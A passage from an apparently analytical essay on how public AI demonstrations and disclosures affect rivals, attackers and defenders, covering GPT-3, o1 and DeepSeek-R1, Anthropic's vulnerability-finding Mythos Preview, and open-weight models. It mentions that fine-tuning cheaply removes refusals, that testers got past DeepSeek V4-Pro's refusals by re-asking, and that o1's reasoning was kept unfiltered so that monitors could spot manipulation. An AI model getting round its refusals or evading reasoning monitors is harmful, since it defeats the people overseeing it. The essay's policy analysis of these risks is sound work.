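EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier gives inconsistent estimates of the time this saved. He gives one month in his summary, as in the table, but two weeks in his fuller discussion, with an interval of zero to six weeks.

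The evidence for the six-month figure is thin too. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that his colleagues had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that "GPT-3 did add an organizational push". Another researcher thought GPT-3 had probably moved other laboratories toward scaling about a year early.

Cottier also tried to work out how surprising GPT-3 had been. By the average trend in computing power, a model of its scale should have arrived about 25 months later than it did. When he allowed for the fact that some developers always spend far more than the average, the delay shrank to two months. The researcher's remark suggested 12. He gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

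$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Most of the 11 months comes from the first estimate, which Cottier trusted less than the second. If the second is right, OpenAI built its model barely earlier than expected, and another laboratory might soon have built a similar one anyway.

The table's six months for publicity and two months for the training code describe different developers, so they don't show that publicity had three times the effect. The six months apply to two of the richest laboratories in the world, and the two months to EleutherAI, a collective whose members mostly worked part-time. Meta, which had more money and staff than EleutherAI, would have saved only two weeks by having the code. The estimates are easier to defend if they mean that publicity mattered most to developers who could already build such a model, while the details mattered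 most to those who were struggling to build one.

### When people noticed GPT-3

OpenAI seems to have tried to limit the attention GPT-3 received. Cottier estimated that the company delayed the paper by about four months, and the paper avoided hype and discussed the model's weaknesses. Interest surged after OpenAI began to offer hosted access and users posted their results on Twitter, not when the paper came out.

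The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and its scores on dozens of tests, but readers had to guess what it would be good for. The hosted model was a much more effective demonstration for the general public, because people could see it write a program or a convincing essay. Researchers at Google and DeepMind read technical papers as part of their job, and may have taken GPT-3 seriously without seeing examples on Twitter. Cottier was very uncertain whether the hype had influenced the decisions of any particular leading laboratory.

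### Why the GPT-3 case cannot settle the question

The study has a serious weakness as evidence about secrecy. In all nine of Cottier's cases, the developers had published the architecture, the settings and an account of the training, so he could not compare rivals who knew the details with rivals who had only heard about the results. If OpenAI had withheld the details, they might have proved more valuable than they seemed when they were freely available.

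Cottier also could not separate the paper's effect from those of the later publicity and inside knowledge. GPT-3 had probably finished training about seven months before OpenAI published the paper, and people at different laboratories talk to one another, so some rivals may have known about the model before the public did.

Even the insight that Google and DeepMind lacked was partly a technical detail. They learned that a familiar kind of network became far more useful when it was very large, and they could learn this only because OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size. If OpenAI had shown what GPT-3 could write but kept its size secret, rivals might have spent months looking for a new algorithm that didn't exist. Some of the six months that Cottier credited to knowledge of GPT-3 should therefore be credited to the technical details OpenAI disclosed.

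Another problem is that he mostly studied models that developers finished and announced. The best evidence that withholding details works would be projects that companies abandoned because they couldn't work out how to train a large model. Such failures are the hardest evidence to find, because the companies probably did not tell anyone about them.

A better test would be a model that a developer demonstrated publicly while concealing how it worked. OpenAI announced one in September 2024.

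### OpenAI demonstrates o1 and hides its reasoning

OpenAI's o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits it with making the term "reasoning model" widely known. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. It also did better than experts with doctorates on a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

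OpenAI described o1's training method only in general terms. It said that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, and that o1 kept improving with more computing power for this training or more time to reason. The announcement did not explain the algorithm, list the training problems or give the model's size.

Users could not read most of the reasoning either. OpenAI published a few examples from an early version, o1-preview, but otherwise showed only a model-written summary. It gave competitive advantage and user experience as two reasons, and a third concerned safety. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought for problems, such as signs that a model was manipulating the user. Training the model to make its reasoning look acceptable might hide such problems, so OpenAI did not train it this way, and it did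 not want to show users the unfiltered text.

Hiding the reasoning made distillation harder, but rivals now knew that long reasoning worked, that reinforcement learning could produce it, and that it was worth spending more on both. OpenAI had thus raised the investment formula's $q$, the rival's estimate of the chance that the goal is reachable, and had hinted at how to reach it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

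Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI gives these dates in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), published the next day.

Other developers had responded even sooner. Google already had an experimental reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Alibaba had QwQ. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) cites a December 2024 "reproduction report" on such systems. R1 and k1.5 stand out because their developers claimed to match o1 and published papers explaining how.

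*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on AIME, slightly above the score OpenAI had announced for o1. On the science questions, R1 got 71.5% right and o1 about 77%. Each company tested its own model, so small differences do not mean much. Early users mostly found R1 a little weaker than o1 but ahead of almost everything else at reasoning, according to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*.

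DeepSeek's method was surprisingly simple. The company started from V3-Base, a model it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt with the right final answer earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0, whatever the reasoning looked like. (The model could also earn a reward for presenting its reasoning and answer in the required format.) DeepSeek then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

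$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

The term std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts like attempt $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If four of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training.

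DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero purely in this way. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The model wrote longer and longer chains of reasoning and began to check its own work, although nobody had given it examples of how to do so.

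R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base to make R1. It trained the model first on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then with more reinforcement learning, and finally on writing and general conversation.

The method only works if the starting model is good enough. If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so it may have been able to do this so soon after o1 partly because it had only just built a suitable starting model.

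### How DeepSeek managed it so quickly

DeepSeek may already have been close to developing a reasoning model like o1. Before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek had introduced the algorithm whose formula appears above in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Second Thoughts that papers from that year show DeepSeek was already trying to teach language models to reason through reinforcement learning. The engineering in DeepSeek's papers is also too detailed to have been simply copied from someone else's work.

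The timing counts against this explanation. OpenAI had worked on the techniques behind o1 for years, while most other laboratories, including several with far more money than DeepSeek, released no reasoning models. Then several such models appeared within about four months of the announcement. Work on some of them must have begun before September, but the announcement probably had some influence.

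OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the announcement had helped. He wrote in December 2024 that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". He had an obvious interest in presenting rivals as imitators, but Hendrycks, who did not work for OpenAI, also argued that the company's proof of concept "did most of the heavy lifting" and led other companies to form teams to replicate it. Knowing which approaches to avoid also saved time. Many researchers had expected that a model would need to search through a tree of possible solutions, as chess programs do, but this did not work for R1.

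In its announcement, though, OpenAI did not tell rivals to avoid tree search. Hendrycks believed such details had slowly leaked through conversations at parties in San Francisco. He cited no particular conversation, and DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, far from San Francisco. But if he is right, o1 is a less clean test of withholding details than it looks, because rivals had some of what OpenAI had tried to withhold.

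Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 model makes it less likely that DeepSeek had a unique advantage. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports that earlier published work on scaling up reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results. Yet Moonshot, like DeepSeek, got strong results without tree search or a separate model to judge each step of the reasoning. The two companies reached similar conclusions at the same time, which suggests that they drew on something available to both, possibly OpenAI's announcement, the published research or the gossip.

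Finally, some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained on o1's outputs. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained data from OpenAI's models without permission. Second Thoughts also mentioned a rumour that DeepSeek had obtained o1's raw reasoning, but stressed that nobody had substantiated any of this.

DeepSeek replied in an appendix to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It said that it had pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said that it had not included those answers intentionally. It also said that human annotators and its own V3 model had rewritten R1-Zero's outputs to produce the readable examples used to start R1's training.

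This reply is plausible, though outsiders cannot check the training data. By this account, OpenAI's models may have helped with pre-training. But V3 came out only three months after o1, so most of the OpenAI answers on those web pages were probably from older models that did not reason at length. Ordinary web pages could hardly have contained much of o1's reasoning either, because o1 did not show it to users.

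The R1-Zero experiment is better evidence than the denial, because other people could repeat it. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) cites TinyZero, a small-scale reproduction of R1-Zero from the same month as DeepSeek's paper. If reinforcement learning produces long reasoning without examples to imitate, DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs for the central part of its method, though it may still have used some of them to save time.

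The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek already had the algorithm and the staff, V3 gave it a good enough model to start from, and o1 led it to put its effort into this kind of training. Working out how many months o1 saved DeepSeek would require knowing when it began work on R1, which the company has not made clear.

### What four months were worth to OpenAI

Hiding the details did not prevent competition for long, but until R1 arrived, OpenAI had little competition in advanced reasoning models. At that point, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, according to Interconnects. Few customers would pay 27 times as much for a model that was only slightly better. OpenAI still had an advantage, because it had developed a stronger model, o3, that was not yet generally available.

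Rivals could catch up quickly partly because reasoning models were new. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that developers had spent little on this kind of training, so several companies could produce a good reasoning model from a strong pre-trained one. He expected this to end soon as everyone increased their spending. One outside estimate put DeepSeek's cost of developing R1 from V3 in the low millions of dollars, perhaps as high as $10 million, far less than the $49 million of computing power that Cottier estimated for GPT-3.

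### How the R1 paper affected everyone else

DeepSeek explained the method, which OpenAI had declined to do. Lambert called this a turning point because researchers had previously had no authoritative paper on reasoning models and had relied on potentially misleading blog posts. He expected others to build on R1's recipe immediately.

The TinyZero project appeared within 11 days of DeepSeek's paper. Another project, DeepScaleR, soon claimed to have surpassed o1-preview in mathematics with a model of only 1.5 billion weights. Second Thoughts quotes a report in The Information that Meta had set up several "war rooms" of researchers to study DeepSeek's work and use what they learned to improve Meta's own models.

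The speed of these reactions suggests that technical details are valuable after all, especially to people outside the leading laboratories. University researchers had known since September that reasoning models were possible, but they lacked a method they could afford to try. Some of them were using the method within days of reading about it. But TinyZero was a minimal, small-scale demonstration, so the 11 days are not comparable to the four months it took to match o1.

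DeepSeek also published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and several smaller models at the same time as the R1 paper. Lambert pointed out that R1 itself was the easiest source of reasoning examples to train on. So it is hard to tell how much of the research that followed was due to the paper and how much to the weights.

The first version of the paper also left out some details. Lambert complained that it gave no details of the problems used for training, which he considered crucial, and little about the software for such a large reinforcement learning run. The revised version supplied much of this information, including the use of about 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming problems, and the size of each adjustment to the weights. Researchers had already made a great deal of progress without it. The general recipe seems to have helped them more than the exact numbers, much as knowing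 GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI only a few weeks.

### What the two cases say together

Rivals took seven months to surpass GPT-3, whose details were largely public, but only a little over four to match o1, whose details were secret. If withholding details were the main thing that slowed rivals, o1 should have taken them longer. The cost of computing power explains the difference better. A model like GPT-3 required an enormous training run from scratch, while a reasoning model in early 2025 required a comparatively cheap addition to the kind of model several companies already had.

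A laboratory with enough chips, good engineers and a strong model to start from can build a similar model within months of a public demonstration, even if it has to work out most of the details itself. Publicity alone does little for groups without those resources. After GPT-3, EleutherAI had enthusiasm and most of the technical details, but not enough chips.

But OpenAI did disclose o1's general method along with its results, by naming reinforcement learning and reporting that more of it improved performance. If OpenAI had published only the scores, rivals would have had to guess whether the improvement came from better data, a new architecture or some kind of search, and they might have taken considerably longer to reproduce it. Neither case can be used to estimate how much longer, because both demonstrations came with a strong hint about how to reproduce the result.

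Both cases also lack a rival that was unaware of the demonstration. DeepMind was scaling up language models before GPT-3, and DeepSeek was working on reinforcement learning before o1, so both would probably have built comparable models eventually. Estimates of how much the demonstrations sped them up are guesses. For GPT-3, Cottier guessed six months, with an interval of one to 18 months, and one of the researchers he consulted guessed about a year.

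## What a public demonstration tells misusers, defenders and governments

Besides rival laboratories, a public demonstration can reach criminals, spies, security engineers and lawmakers, few of whom want to build their own model. It may give criminals ideas and warn security engineers of a threat. Whether it increases or reduces misuse depends largely on who can act on it first.

### Data, ideas and attention

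*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which harmful actors may have overlooked or underestimated.

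Withholding technical details guards against data hazards. A demonstration mostly creates idea hazards and attention hazards, and announcements about AI and hacking are probably more of an attention hazard. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held a contest for programs that find security flaws on their own, so the idea was at least ten years old when AI companies began to advertise it. The new information available to attackers in 2026 was that such programs had started to work very well.

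Attention hazards are awkward for people who care about safety, because a warning draws as much attention as an advertisement does.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The standard example of an attention hazard is a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a future leader of al-Qaeda, told a colleague that they had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept expressing concern publicly about how easy the weapons were to make. Al-Qaeda then started a small biological weapons programme, which apparently never produced a usable weapon.

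A terrorist's own private account is usually the best available evidence of his motives. But al-Zawahiri was arguing for a weapons programme, so he had a reason to stress how much the enemy feared one. He might also have got the idea elsewhere. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tried to make biological weapons some years before, and its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway made news worldwide. The Western warnings may only have made al-Qaeda interested sooner than it would have been anyway.

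The memo also doesn't cover groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them, or how much the warnings improved defences. It is one case, so it shows that attention hazards are real but not how common they are. In AI, press coverage of GPT-2 seems to have prompted talk of misuse but no misuse that OpenAI could find.

In the memo, al-Zawahiri was struck by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. This suggests that announcing "our model can do this for people with no training" is riskier than announcing "our model can do this".

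### The argument for warning people

Defenders cannot prepare for a capability they have never heard of. A hospital will not pay for faster software updates, a foundation will not fund security work, and a legislature will not pass a law unless somebody has told them why it is urgent. A developer can privately warn a few large organisations, but not everyone who runs a computer. Skilled attackers, however, follow the field closely and may not need an announcement to learn of the capability.

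A simple calculation shows what decides between the two effects. Suppose that defenders need $R$ months to repair their systems, and that attackers get a usable tool $T$ months after a public warning. Without the warning, the defenders start only when the attacks do, so $n$ attackers have $R$ months in which to do damage. With it, a larger number of attackers, $n'$, have only $R - T$ months. If the damage is proportional to the number of attackers and the time they have, the warning does more harm than good when

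$$n'(R - T) > nR$$

If $R$ were nine months and $T$ were six, to use invented values, the publicity would do net harm only if it more than tripled the number of attackers. If $T$ were longer than nine months, the defenders would finish in time and the extra attackers wouldn't matter. But if $T$ were zero, because attackers could act on the idea with tools they already had, every additional attacker would make things worse.

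Warnings can also shorten $R$ by persuading people to spend money on repairs, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Still, the calculation suggests asking of any demonstration how long attackers will have to wait for something comparable and how fast defenders can fix what is wrong.

### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test case because Anthropic meant it as a warning. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, after accidentally exposing some drafts. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program that uses it.

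*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple procedure for finding vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, and assigned different files to different copies of the model. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

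They described three of the results at length or in part:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, which turned up several dozen other findings too, cost less than $20,000.
- FFmpeg, which countless programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw. Anthropic said that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues thought this one would be hard to exploit.
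- In Linux, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. One such exploit took under a day and cost under $2,000.

The widely quoted figure of 181 working Firefox exploits comes from tests on an imitation of one part of the browser, without the "sandbox" that normally keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer, as Carlini and colleagues explain in a footnote. The comparison with the previous model, Opus 4.6, is still fair because both models faced the same test. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully updated targets, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none.

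Two other statements probably mattered more to outsiders than these scores. The first was that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. This is the kind of claim that attracted al-Zawahiri's attention. The second was that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any laboratory making the same improvements could expect something similar.

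### What Anthropic held back

Maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic made its announcement. Carlini and colleagues therefore left out the details of the rest, in some cases even the name of the software. Those details were a data hazard, because an attacker could have used an exact description of an unrepaired flaw the day it was published, so $T$ would have been close to zero.

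Anthropic published a hash of each withheld document it mentioned so that people could check its claims later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches. The company promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues conceded that a hash proves nothing about the contents of a file, which could be empty.

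Fixing a flaw shows attackers where it was. Mythos Preview could write an exploit for a known flaw given only the flaw's public identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed it, so users who are slow to install updates are in more danger than they used to be.

Anthropic followed a similar policy with a demonstration in October. Kumari reported in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that an internal model had combined flaws in several widely used products into complete attacks. Anthropic said Google had already repaired the 62 catalogued flaws it reported in Chrome. A demonstration held after repairs helps attackers much less than one held before them, but it also gives defenders less notice.

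### Who received the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

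The aim was to give these organisations a head start before other companies had comparable models. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, as CyberScoop reported.

### How long the head start lasted

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

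The simulated network had nobody defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. About three weeks after the announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation in two of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported this result and that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on some of the puzzles.

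Later tests showed a somewhat larger gap. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed the simulation in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, though ten attempts per model are too few to measure the difference precisely. Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it had failed in April. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explained that some of the early comparisons had used a preliminary version of Mythos that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had a much stronger one.

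GPT-5.5 came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have trained it in response. The two companies had been making similar progress at the same time. If Anthropic had kept quiet, GPT-5.5 would still have arrived, and defenders would not have had the warning that the announcement gave them.

For attackers, though, $T$ was longer than three weeks. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and reserved a less restricted version for vetted defenders, so a criminal would have had to get past the safeguards first.

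### Repairs

Companies that own their code quickly used the head start. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The update also reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within about a month.

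Volunteers, by contrast, maintain much open-source software. They were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The next table gives the available counts, which cover different kinds of flaws and so cannot be added together.

| Flaws | Number | Repairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
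| Flaws found by 33 surveyed partners (April to July) and by Anthropic's own scanning (April to October) | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | 7% |
| Flaws of any severity Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The middle row combines figures from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026). The partners reported their part of these figures themselves in a survey. The last row draws on Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), where the company says human review limits how fast it can report flaws.

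Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed these numbers since April and is unimpressed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that in November Anthropic's detailed ledger marked only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably understates the progress, since the dashboard's count of repairs rose from 421 to 629 in the same period. Garrity had already complained that the two sources did not match.

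Even the higher count implies only about 100 repairs a month, and at that rate maintainers would need more than three and a half years to deal with the other 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of those may turn out to be trivial or imaginary, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. But for open-source software, $R$ is clearly much longer than Mythos's lead of a few months. The warning was most useful to companies that could repair their own products within weeks.

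### Governments and the wider release

Government officials reacted quickly. Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by early May the White House had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Axios also reported that the Trump administration was considering a safety review for new AI models. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies sign up for its own programme for defenders. AISI used its results to urge organisations to install updates promptly, control access and keep good logs.

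Some of this would have happened without a public announcement. Anthropic had been talking to American officials about the model, and AISI got to test it. The announcement mattered more for those without such contacts, including most local governments and the public.

In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such models, and in June it said it had yet to develop them. By October, the public could use Claude Fable 5.1, the safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5.1, to look for and fix flaws in their own code. Security professionals could apply to be vetted for one of three levels of less restricted access. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for the highest level, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight control.

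The public therefore got a safeguarded successor to the first Mythos model after about half a year of restricted access at most, which was enough time for Mozilla but much too little for the volunteers.

### Whether the announcement prompted attacks

Garrity checked the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that he could attribute to Anthropic against VulnCheck's records of real attacks and found that attackers had used two of them. He took this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders fixed the worst ones in time.

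Neither reading settles whether the announcement gave anyone the idea. His data do not show why the attackers chose those two flaws, and would not include a criminal who read about Mythos and then used another model to find a different flaw. Anthropic's May update describes no attack prompted by its announcement, though Anthropic might not know of one. An increase in AI-assisted hacking after April would also be weak evidence that the announcement prompted attacks, because publicly available models were improving at the same time. Actual repairs support the case that the announcement was a useful warning, while the case that it was an attention hazard relies on an analogy with the al-Qaeda memo.

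### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Some critics considered Project Glasswing marketing. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic replied, in effect, that describing unrepaired flaws would endanger the software's users, and that the usual practice is to wait 90 days before publishing details. It also pointed to outside testers.

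AISI's results make it hard to dismiss the model's abilities as invented, but Anthropic seems to have overstated how serious the flaws were. In April, contractors hired by the company agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared Claude's ratings with those of the maintainers. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service and rated six others as low severity.

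Another criticism is that weaker models could have found the same flaws. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user. Anthropic largely agrees about finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and advised defenders to start with the models already available. In May, customers of another Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They managed this mostly because they were fixing their own code.

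In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that their main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was one of the main reasons for the limited release. This is a good reason to restrict access, because attackers need working exploits while defenders can often repair a flaw without one. But it makes the announcement look riskier. If public models could already find serious flaws in April, a skilled attacker who could write his own exploits did not have to wait for Mythos, and $T$ was close to zero for him.

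Selected access also favours large firms. In April, Apple and JPMorganChase could search their systems for flaws with the best available model, while a small software company or a regional bank could not. Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose software billions of people rely on, so that the repairs would protect those people too. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, let their maintainers apply for access, and in October opened the lowest tier of its programme to individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws.

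This works for shared software such as Firefox, where everyone who installs the update benefits. It does little for a small company that runs its own code, which no Glasswing partner had reason to examine. Such a company learned in April that the danger had grown, but it could only use the weaker models available to everyone else, including the attackers.

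## How open-weight releases change the comparison

Anyone could download some of the weaker models available to that small company and its attackers. An attacker with a downloaded model doesn't need an account or any knowledge of how the developer made it. Open weights can therefore contribute to misuse much more directly than technical details can.

### What people can do with the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that Meta used 3.3 million hours of chip time to train its Llama 2 models, which would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 rental prices.

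Running a finished model can be far cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices. The attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the largest open models need powerful hardware. Running Kimi K3 on your own computer is unrealistic, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so most of its users have to rent servers.

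People who have the weights can also change the model without the developer's consent, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals at little cost. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards by accident. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks in AISI's tests, the testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning, by asking again a few times.

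The developer of an open-weight model normally cannot see what people do with their copies. A cloud company that hosts the model knows which customers are using it, so it could help with monitoring, but nobody monitors a copy on a private machine. The developer also cannot take the weights back. If it stops offering the download, people will go on sharing the copies they have. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

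Once someone releases the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, withholding the technical details of a closed model with the same capability does little to prevent misuse. A fraudster who learned the closed model's architecture would still have to spend an enormous amount to build something he could already download. Secrecy still matters for capabilities that no open model has yet.

Even there, secrecy may affect misuse mainly by delaying the companies that publish weights. In the earlier example with invented numbers, withholding a detail directly stopped three of 1,000 misusers over two years. Suppose 480 of the others rely on downloaded weights, or 20 a month. If secrecy delays the next open model by a month, and the older weights are too weak for half of that month's 20, the delay hinders ten people, more than three times as many as secrecy stops directly. This is the best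 argument that keeping technical details secret reduces misuse, and it depends entirely on secrecy slowing open-weight developers.

### Weights and technical reports

A model's technical report and its weights help different people. Developers often publish them together, as DeepSeek did with R1, and people tend to discuss the two as a single act of openness.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can use its weights without reading the technical report, but would gain almost nothing from the report alone. A competitor can use both, but if it already has a strong model, it may learn more from the report. It could apply a better training method to its own larger model, whereas the downloaded model might be weaker than the one it has.

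A developer that releases a model's weights without a technical report still discloses its architecture and size, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its parts fit together. Competitors can also train their own models on its outputs or build on its weights. But they do not learn what data the developer used, which experiments failed, or how it organized the training.

A developer worried mainly about misuse should therefore be much more reluctant to publish weights than to publish a report, unless the report explains how to teach an existing model something dangerous. Such instructions become more useful to a criminal group as the weights it can download get better. A developer worried mainly about competitors has good reason to withhold both the weights and the report.

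### The marginal-risk framework

An open model that can help a criminal is not necessarily much of an additional danger, since the criminal may have other tools. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond existing technology or closed models. Their framework has six steps, and one of their examples was the use of AI to find software flaws:

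1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst should say who would do what, and with what resources. The attackers here might be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, using a downloaded model to search software for flaws.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Attackers have long used automatic tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. They also have the advantage of needing only one usable flaw.
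3. **Assess the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and arrange their systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably stop this kind of misuse, because honest security staff make the same requests.
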